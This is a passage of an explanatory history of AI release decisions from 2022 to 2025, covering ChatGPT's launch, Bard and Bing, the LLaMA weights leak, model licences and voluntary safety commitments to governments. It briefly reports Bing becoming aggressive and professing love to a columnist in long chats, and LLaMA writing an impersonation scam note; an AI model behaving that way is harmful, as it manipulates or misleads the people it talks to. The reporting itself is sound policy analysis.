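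His account is plausible, but he gave it more than three years later, when it suited Google to seem careful rather than slow. Google's next steps suggest that it did have a standard for release but was willing to change it. When it announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, it said that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products and that, because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. LaMDA still had some of its faults from November, but a competitor had given Google more to lose by waiting.

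Google's position in the release game was therefore also different from OpenAI's. As long as no competitor had a popular chatbot, Google earned more by keeping LaMDA private and protecting its search business, so it would hold back without a promise from anyone else. Once another company released a popular chatbot, people might leave Google's search engine anyway, and Google no longer had that reason to wait.

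### Claude in 2022, and whether there was a norm

Anthropic's restraint had more to do with competition between laboratories. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and worried that even a demonstration could do so. Anthropic began to offer Claude more widely in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Chief executive Dario Amodei told Time in 2024 that holding back was probably right but not clear-cut.

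Anthropic gave up a possible lead by waiting, and unlike Google it had no advertising business to protect. This makes it the clearest case in the period of a company holding back a chatbot because of its effect on everyone else. But Anthropic made the decision on its own, and its reason for waiting depended on what others did. That reason no longer applied once OpenAI had shown the world what a chatbot could do.

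DeepMind described a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022 and did not release it either. Hassabis has since said that the leading laboratories had "fairly equivalent systems at the time". If several developers had held back partly because they expected the others to, then OpenAI's launch would have let them down even without a written agreement. There is some evidence that Anthropic held back for this reason, but very little that Google did. At most there was a weak norm among a few laboratories, with many exceptions, and others had acted against it months before OpenAI did. Meta let Americans talk to BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, and in November it put up a demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, which it took down after three days of complaints about invented facts.

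### How OpenAI came to launch ChatGPT

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and was preparing to release it the following year. According to the New York Times report *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, which Willison discusses, OpenAI released ChatGPT first mainly because it did not want other companies to upstage it with their own chatbots. So OpenAI was not reassured that Google and Anthropic were holding back, either because it did not know how long they would wait or because it did not count on them to keep waiting.

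Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity* (2023) adds that executives described the public release as a last resort after earlier setbacks, and that its popularity surprised them. The model was not a great leap, since ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, a family of models that programmers had been able to use through OpenAI's API for months. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation and made it free and open to nearly anyone. Two months after its release, it had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to people the Times interviewed.

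OpenAI's board did not make the decision to release ChatGPT. Helen Toner, who was a director at the time, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance and that it "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Altman said he disagreed strongly with her recollection. He said that OpenAI had often discussed its release plans with the board, and that ChatGPT was a low-key research preview of a model that was already available. The two accounts could both be true, since a board can know the general plan without knowing about a particular launch. Toner's complaint matters because the board's job was to make sure that OpenAI served humanity and not its investors, and the directors could hardly restrain a release they did not know about, whether or not OpenAI owed them a warning.

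### The case for releasing early

OpenAI gave its general case for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay that Altman published in February 2023. The company argued that tests inside a company cannot reveal everything millions of people will try to do with a model. If developers release weaker systems first, they can find the problems while the damage is still small. Gradual releases also give the public, companies and governments time to adapt and to decide what rules they want before much stronger systems exist. Keeping everything secret until the technology is very powerful would cause a sudden shock and leave the decisions to a few people in a few laboratories.

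Fridman extended the argument when he put it to Tegmark, suggesting that developers should release often and openly while their systems are still fairly stupid, and stop when they see signs of human-level intelligence.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it would learn from users. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI revised ChatGPT's behaviour guidelines in December 2022, shortly after the launch, because of what it had learned. Altman was also open about the product's faults, and warned users that month not to rely on it for anything important. Even Gawdat's account helps OpenAI's case, because he said ChatGPT showed the public what AI could already do, and compared it to Netscape, the web browser that made ordinary people notice the internet. Before that, the people who had seen what LaMDA could do were mostly Google staff.

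Gawdat calls Altman a good person but objects that AI develops faster than people can learn from each release. I think this depends partly on how much one expects to learn.

The last step in Fridman's version is harder to defend, because releasing early makes the later stages safer only if developers can stop when they need to. A popular product attracts investors and competitors who make stopping harder. Tegmark believed Altman and Hassabis meant well but that the race was already making it hard for them to slow down. "No player can pause alone," he wrote. OpenAI's argument favours gradual release, but a free website open to nearly everyone is not obviously gradual. The company could have learned a good deal from a smaller launch, as it had with GPT-2.

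### Code red, Bard and Bing

Google reacted within weeks. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red", and Pichai moved teams from research, safety and other areas to work on AI products. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion.

Google announced Bard on 6 February, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Both companies' previews contained factual errors. One of Bard's errors, about a space telescope, appeared in an advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. So the reputational risk Dean had described was real. Mollman (2023) reported that by March, Google employees were questioning Pichai about the plan for Bard after a demo that one report called "demoralizing".

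In long conversations, Bing became aggressive, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft limited the length of chats within days of the worst reports. Google opened Bard to the public in Britain and the United States on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for serious risks before public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had bypassed it. He said that in 2022 Microsoft began testing in India a new version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He also said colleagues told him the board had not approved the test. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and did nothing to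 prevent a wider launch.

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's directors learned of the test when an employee told one of them about it in a hallway, after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey lists this among the episodes that made the directors lose trust in Altman, whom they briefly removed in November 2023.

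This is the best candidate for a broken agreement in the history of ChatGPT. Both companies had accepted the rule, and Microsoft later said it had not followed the procedure. Some doubt remains because outsiders cannot check whether a small test counted as a release under the board's unpublished rules. Neither company has announced any penalty. OpenAI was in a weak position to impose one because Microsoft was its largest investor and supplied its computing power.

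OpenAI had promised Google and Anthropic nothing before it launched ChatGPT, so the launch broke no agreement with them. Each company had made its own decision to hold back its chatbot.

### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter proposing the missing agreement. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would check. The signatories also called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

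The letter covered the training of models, not their release. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing would have stayed online, and Google could have continued releasing Bard, which was weaker than GPT-4. The letter abandoned the goal of keeping chatbots from the public and called for a delay to the next generation.

More than 1,000 people had signed the letter when it became news, and over 30,000 eventually did. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign. Signing did not commit anyone to much. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and it released its first model in November, after the six months had ended.

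The letter quoted a February essay from OpenAI, in which Altman had written that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories replied that this point had come. Altman disagreed. At an event in April he said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, though he also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was describing the company's plans, and nobody could have held OpenAI to them as a promise.

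Pichai told the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that he saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. Gawdat, paraphrasing Pichai, described a prisoner's dilemma in which Google could not stop because Meta, Amazon or two teenagers in a garage might carry on. The letter's only answer to that problem was government action, which was unlikely to arrive within weeks.

Some of the confusion about an agreement may come from this period. The host of the *Young and Profiting* interview described the open letter as a warning about extinction from executives at OpenAI and DeepMind. That warning was a separate, one-sentence statement from May 2023, which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did sign. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and it contained no promise to withhold or delay anything.

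In May 2023, less than two months into the proposed pause, Google announced that it was training a new model called Gemini. When it presented Gemini in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. The signatories had wanted laboratories to postpone training models this powerful, but Google had never agreed to.

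## LLaMA in 2023: weights shared under a research licence and then leaked

In February 2023, while Google was preparing to open Bard to the public, Meta began giving researchers the weights of a language model called LLaMA. Google and Anthropic had held back their chatbots without promising anyone they would, but Meta required everyone who received LLaMA to accept a licence first. A week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network.

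### What Meta offered

Meta's post *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) announced four versions of the model, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta had trained the two largest on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and it reported that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3, a model 13 times its size, on most tests. Meta wanted a model that researchers without much hardware could study, but LLaMA's small size later made it just as convenient for everyone else.

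Meta let anyone have the code that runs the model, but it gave the weights only to applicants it approved case by case. Approved applicants could be academics, people in government or civil society, or staff of industrial research laboratories. Meta said its aim was "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* described the permission as "personal to you". The licence holder could use the model only for non-commercial research, and not for surveillance or military purposes. Any breach ended the licence automatically, and lawsuits had to go to the courts of San Mateo County, California.

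The licence let people distribute copies of the weights "solely for your non-commercial research purposes", provided they attached the licence. Posting the weights for anyone to use for any purpose almost certainly went beyond that, so the leak was very probably a breach, but a flat ban on sharing them would have left less room for dispute.

### The torrent

On 3 March someone using the name "llamanon" posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. (Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to the evening before.) The link led to a torrent, which lets people copy a file from one another's computers without a central website. Another user proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, saying this would save Meta bandwidth. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language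 model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model publicly available at the time.

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, wanted to try the model but found the torrent slow. Among the files he had already downloaded, he found the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked and was almost 20 times faster than the torrent. Presser announced this on Twitter, and Meta shut the link off within two hours. He then began copying the weights to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and the copy was up 90 minutes later.

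Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement published in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research.

Meta never said how many people it had approved, but the risk of a leak depends heavily on that number. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak is then about 0.4% with four recipients and about 63% with 1,000. OpenAI had shared the unreleased GPT-2 with research groups at four institutions, and none is known to have leaked it. Meta took applications worldwide through an online form, so it could have vetted each applicant carefully and still expected a leak.

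### What the takedown requests achieved

Meta began asking websites to remove the weights within days. Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open models, took down the copies that Meta complained about, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload more. On 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove Presser's project, which contained a script that fetched the weights from his copy. GitHub removed the project and other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in all.

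This made the weights harder to find on the sites where most programmers look, but it did not affect the torrent, which had no operator to receive a notice.

Meta could probably have identified the leaker easily. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked files contained a unique identifier, and Presser assumed that Meta could check the links it had sent out against the one in the torrent. But Meta has not named anyone or announced any sanction, and no lawsuit over the leak is publicly known. It may have dealt with the person privately. It also had reasons not to pursue the matter, since suing a researcher would have looked inconsistent with its talk of open science, and a court might have ruled that Meta did not own the weights.

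### What people built in the following weeks

Most of the early work went into making LLaMA run on cheaper machines. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in an AI newsletter, reports that one user got the largest version running on a single data-centre chip and that the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program for running the model on ordinary computers. Many later tools for running models at home rely on it.

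Other people turned LLaMA into chatbots. Like GPT-2, it only continued a text, so users had to write the start of an answer instead of asking a question. Presser thought someone would produce a home version of ChatGPT within a year or two. Researchers at Stanford University announced one, Alpaca, that same month. They had trained the smallest LLaMA further on examples of instructions and answers. Another group made Vicuna by training LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT.

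These academic teams kept to Meta's terms. Stanford withheld Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta, and Ballard Spahr (2023), a law firm, noted that Vicuna was likewise available only for non-commercial use. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out that careful researchers would obey the licence while bad actors used the leaked copy. In April a company called Together began RedPajama, an independent replication of LLaMA, by rebuilding the training data from public sources. Anyone who trained a model on that data would have no obligations to Meta.

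### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June the leaders of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Hawley's office published the letter as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023).

The senators faulted Meta, writing that it "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They acknowledged that open models help research and competition. But Meta had published little about safety beyond measurements of bias and toxicity, and LLaMA lacked even the basic refusals of a commercial chatbot. For example, it wrote a note in which someone poses as a person's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT refused to write.

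They asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. The questions included how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to stop the weights spreading, and whether it had considered offering an API or letting researchers use the model on Meta's own machines. The last of these was the most pointed, because OpenAI had been offering GPT-3 through an API for three years. Meta has not published any reply.

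Meta then did the opposite of what the senators seemed to want. About a week after their letter, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was working on a version of LLaMA that businesses could use. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, and almost anyone could download the weights and use them commercially, subject to a list of prohibited uses. There is no good evidence that the leak caused this change. Meta already favoured openness, and Zuckerberg wanted the model to power products. But the leak had shown how much work outside programmers would do on Meta's model without pay, and it had removed one argument for caution because the first LLaMA was already public.

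Meta's original restriction therefore held for one week before the weights leaked, and Meta dropped the policy less than five months after adopting it. Meta kept publishing weights until April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder described as Meta's first model without published weights.

### Why the licence did not follow the weights

Meta's clearest legal claim was against the leaker, who had accepted the licence, but Meta might not have recovered much. Courts normally base damages for breach of contract on the financial loss it caused. Meta would have struggled to put a figure on its loss from copies of a model it was giving away, and the licence set no fixed penalty.

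The people who downloaded the torrent had not clicked on anything. Meta had tried to cover them by writing that anyone who used the software thereby agreed to the terms. American courts generally want evidence that a user had fair notice of such terms, though, and someone who gets files from a stranger may never have seen them. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that a developer's terms can bind at most the people who deal with that developer. (Meta has used the same device since. In the Llama 2 licence, Meta claims to bind anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model.)

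Copyright binds everybody, including people who have signed nothing. Someone who copies a novel from a torrent, for example, infringes the author's copyright. So Meta's legal position against the downloaders depended mainly on whether copyright protects model weights.

There are two main reasons to doubt that copyright protects model weights. First, American copyright requires a human author, a rule that Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) traces to Thaler v Perlmutter. People choose a model's design and training data, but a training algorithm sets the billions of individual numbers. Second, copyright covers expression, not how something works. Henderson and Lemley regard weights as, in effect, the procedure by which a model turns an input into an output. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, similarly treats them as functional.

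*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, published in August 2026, still found no settled precedent on whether copyright protects model weights, and described protection as unlikely. European law raises the same doubt, because a weight can only be written as a number, which leaves no room for creative choice. But Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* suggests that the European Union's separate database right might cover weights. A developer could then have a claim in Europe that it lacks in America.

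If copyright does not protect weights, the licence loses most of its legal force. Meta granted permission "under Meta's copyright interests", but a downloader does not need permission to copy something nobody owns, so ending the licence would take nothing away from that person. Even a contract with somebody who did agree may fail, because some American courts refuse to enforce a promise not to copy what copyright law leaves free. Trade secret law is a possible alternative, but it protects only information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and the LLaMA licence had no confidentiality clause. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* argues that both copyright and trade secret law fit weights badly, which leaves a carefully drafted contract as the only real protection. For LLaMA, a contract could bind only the approved recipients.

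Meta's takedown notices worked anyway because they did not need a court's approval. American law shields a website from liability for what its users upload if it promptly removes the material after a copyright complaint. GitHub could therefore protect itself by removing what Meta complained about, without deciding whether Meta owned a copyright in it.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or a court order for a breach of its terms, even though Stable Diffusion's licence forbade harassment and people were openly using the model to make sexual images of others without consent. The San Francisco city attorney sued operators of websites that misused open models in this way, but that was a public case and did not enforce a developer's licence.

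Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban particular harmful uses, because developers who could enforce any licence term they liked could also block competitors and researchers who wanted to examine their models. Some laws, such as California's AI Transparency Act, rely on licences instead. The Act requires a developer's licence to prohibit disabling the hidden labels on AI-made content, and the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled them. This will deter a company that wants to stay on good terms with the developer, but it is much less likely to stop an anonymous person who already has the weights.

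Many developers of open-weight models no longer try to control what people do with them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that 61.4% of 500 leading models carried permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0, which does not restrict what people use the software for. Developers who want control can keep the weights on their own servers, where it matters little whether copyright applies. McCabe argues that leaving weights outside copyright has not prevented exclusive control over what AI systems learn, only moved it elsewhere.

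### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Miqu

Two other releases by people the developer had trusted with a model ended differently. In October 2022 Runway, which makes video and image tools, published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face. Stability AI, which was closely associated with the model and had paid for computing power, had not yet released that version. It asked Hugging Face to remove the files as a leak of its intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c flagged the page as disputed and asked both companies to explain themselves in public.

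Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, because a Runway researcher and a researcher at a Munich university had developed Stable Diffusion. He thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew its request without explaining why. Other users guessed that it had delayed the release to limit sexual images, and one pointed out that the licence of the earlier versions already allowed anyone to publish a modified model. Nobody produced an agreement in which Runway had promised to wait. From what is public, this looks like a quarrel between partners over who could decide on the release, and it can't be counted as a broken promise. Runway later took the page down itself, but by then others had copies, and ZXC172 put one back online (*Stable Diffusion v1.5*).

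The second case was more like the LLaMA leak. Around 28 January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a language model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to The Decoder, users who tested it early found it as good as or better than the best open model from Mistral, a French AI company, and on one test only GPT-4 scored higher. Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose.

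Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that the model was his company's. VentureBeat reported that he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and said that the copy was watermarked. It was an old model, which Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster consider crediting Mistral, but did not ask Hugging Face to remove the model.

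Mistral could be relaxed about its leak. It said it had made good progress since, so the leak did it little harm and advertised its work. Meta also lost little money, because it was not selling LLaMA. A developer whose main product leaked would have much more reason to sue. Still, neither leaker is known to have faced any penalty, so the next person with early access to a model may have had less reason to fear one.

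### Predicted and recorded harm

Some experts thought at the time that the leak combined the worst features of open and closed release. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was still fairly closed to the general public but available to "every malicious actor that seeks it out". Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote that each widely available model was another chance for somebody to discover a dangerous ability. The senators expected spam, fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy.

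They could point to very little harm that had already happened. Their letter mentions that people had used LLaMA to write profiles and chat on the dating app Tinder, and that Stanford had withdrawn its public demo of Alpaca after it gave false and troubling answers. *Runaway LLaMA* adds a chatbot, nicknamed BasedGPT, that users prompted into hate speech. But Stanford had Meta's permission to use the weights, and the programmer behind BasedGPT said he had also downloaded his copy legitimately. So at least two of the three examples would probably have happened without the leak. HeySoCal reported that Vipul Ved Prakash, the head of Together, called the safety worries a "panicked response". He had an interest in saying so because his company was building an open equivalent.

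The lack of recorded harm is weaker evidence that the leak was harmless than it seems. OpenAI can monitor its hosted models for misuse, but nobody can see what people do with LLaMA on their own computers, or tell from a scam email which model wrote it. Harm from open image generators is better documented partly because victims can see the pictures. Any harm after July 2023 would also be hard to attribute to the leak, because by then Meta was giving away a better model.

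The people who predicted serious harm from LLaMA seem to have been wrong, or at least early, as OpenAI had been about GPT-2. Presser made the same comparison in the week of the leak, but he also wrote that sharing such systems freely might become dangerous within the next ten years.

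## Promises to governments: testing and reporting before release

On 21 July 2023, three days after Meta released Llama 2, it and six other American companies made promises to the White House about how they would test and report on new models. Developers made more promises at international summits in November 2023 and May 2024. These promises covered what a developer would do before releasing a model, whereas a licence like LLaMA's tries to control the people who receive one. None of the promises carried a legal penalty. Critics accused companies of breaking them in 2024 and again in 2025, and both times it was hard to establish exactly what the companies had promised.

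### The White House commitments

The other six companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text of their eight commitments is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

The companies promised to red-team all major public releases, meaning that staff and outside experts would attack each model to find out what harm it could do. They would check, for example, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it could copy itself.

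The companies also promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". Each report should include the safety tests the company ran, the model's serious limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

The companies promised to protect unreleased weights as carefully as their most valuable trade secrets. They would give access only to staff who needed the weights for their jobs, and would watch for insiders who might steal or leak them. Meta could still publish weights on purpose, as it had just done with Llama 2. The remaining commitments, such as sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and labelling AI-made images and sound, had less to do with release.

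The companies accepted a general duty to make sure their products were safe before release, but they set no standard for safety and did not agree to let anyone else judge it. None of them promised to withhold a model that did badly in the tests. They also set no deadline for the reports, an omission that became important two years later.

The commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful overall than "any currently released models", such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "currently" means July 2023, the commitments have covered nearly every large model since then, but if it means the date of each new release, they cover only a model more powerful than every model already out. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced in September that eight more companies had joined. The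 version of the commitments published that month instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

The companies meant the promises to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force.

### What the companies agreed at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, he and other leaders met nine companies: the seven that had gone to the White House in July, the French company Mistral, and Elon Musk's xAI. Afterwards, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. Britain would contribute through a new AI Safety Institute, now called AISI.

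Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the summit as Sunak's representative, explained the thinking to MPs on 8 November. His evidence is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He argued that companies do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. He also pointed out that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor. A company with competitors would be under great pressure to cut testing short, because every month of testing is a month without sales. An agreement that all nine companies kept would reduce that pressure, because each would accept a similar delay.

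According to Clifford, the companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. He expected those models in 2024. AISI would test each model in the form the public would get. It could test a chatbot through a chat window, but would need the full model if the developer planned to publish the weights. Britain had not asked for anyone's weights at that stage.

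The document that governments and companies published that day is much vaguer. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They acknowledged that somebody should assess the risks both before and after deployment, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. No company promised to hand over a model, to do so a certain time before release, or to wait for the results.

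The document also makes each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries". Read literally, this gave the American government a stronger claim than the British government to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The heads of the companies were just as careful. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes several of them praising the institute, but none mentioned giving it a model before release. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei looked forward to working with it, and Nick Clegg of Meta hoped to help develop "effective and workable benchmarks".

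### Did anyone break the Bletchley promise?

In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the UK's AI Safety Institute test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that the reports, if true, were concerning, and that any refusal to give access would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley Park.

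The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, dropped the word "reported". In it, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, said the summit had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute". That is much more definite than anything in the statement the companies had joined.

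Showing a breach would require evidence that the companies made a promise, that the promise was specific enough to break, and that someone then did what it ruled out.

The evidence that the companies promised something is fairly good. Clifford told MPs that all nine had signed up. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's written statement of 9 November, mentions "commitments from companies in attendance" to allow testing before deployment. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records a minister telling the Commons the same day that Britain had secured an agreement on government-led testing. In December the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the committee in another session of *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) that the companies had "voluntarily signed up". The government had an interest in making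 its summit sound successful, but Sunak made his announcement with the companies present, and none of them is known to have contradicted him.

The evidence about what the companies promised is poor. When an MP asked whether developers would give full access to their models, Clifford said the statement from the second day showed that they had agreed to provide access for testing. The published statement contains no such commitment. Clifford also called the agreement non-binding and said that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The institute was still negotiating detailed access agreements with three laboratories. Those contracts might have shown what the companies agreed to, but they are not public.

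It is also unclear whether anyone had released a model that the promise covered. Clifford expected the next generation of models to cost between 10 and 100 times as much as GPT-4, which had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April, but nobody had said publicly whether models like these counted as the next generation. Companies that had not yet given access had also not necessarily refused to give it.

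The companies probably made some kind of spoken promise, and some of them were slow to do what British ministers expected, but this is far from proof that they broke an agreement. The government had announced a more definite agreement than the companies had signed, and it suited both sides not to clarify the difference.

The committee sensibly proposed that the government list the models the institute could not get and name any developer that had refused. The government declined. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, it replied in January 2025 that many details of the institute's work with developers were commercially sensitive. More than a year after the summit, the institute was still working on agreements for testing before and after release, according to Wiggin, another law firm. Asked in January 2026 which companies had given early access to their latest models, the minister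 Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

There are reasons for this secrecy, since a test can reveal a planned product launch or a security flaw. But embarrassment is the only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, and a company can't be embarrassed by a refusal that nobody hears about. Companies that cooperate also can't tell whether their competitors do. In the release game, developers hold back only if they will quickly find out when another developer releases a model.

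Even so, the minister told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, and described the work as "voluntary collaboration" (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Companies may cooperate because expert testing is useful to them, regardless of what they promised at Bletchley Park. But the institute has always said that it will not declare a model safe or take responsibility for release decisions. A developer could therefore give it full access, receive alarming results and release the model anyway without breaking the Bletchley promise.

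### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a second summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies promised not to release a model under certain conditions. They included all nine companies from Bletchley Park, along with Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese company Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has a copy of the text, also titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

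Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. In its framework, the company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. It would assess its models against these thresholds before deploying them, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. In the strongest promise in any of these documents, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risks below the thresholds.

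Suppose a company sets its threshold at giving an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon, and its tests show that a new model can do this. The company then adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and filtering what users ask. It may release the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.

As with safety frameworks in general, the company makes every decision in this example, and governments and outside experts contribute only "as appropriate". The signatories also said that they might change their approaches, as long as they explained the changes publicly. A company would clearly break the promise if it released a model it had judged to be over the threshold, but a company that wants to release a model is unlikely to put that judgment in writing. An honest company that was too optimistic about its safeguards could also release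 a dangerous model without breaking its word, as in the unilateralist's curse.

Outsiders can check the promises about openness more easily. The companies agreed to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing the risks of their models. In 2025, critics cited these promises in criticizing Google.

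### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises made to the American government and at international summits. The campaign group PauseAI later set out the events in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) covered the dispute to the end of August.

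| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free of charge, without publishing any safety information |
| 2 April | Told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental" |
| 16 April | Released a nearly identical Preview version with a six-page model card, which did not mention outside testers |
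| 28 April | Added to the card that outside testers had taken part, without naming them |
| Late June | Published a longer report |
| 29 August | Told Fortune that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 |

Google's defence has some merit, because a full report on a model that is still changing may be out of date by the time the final version appears. A trial version also helps the company find faults it would otherwise miss, which was OpenAI's argument for releasing early.

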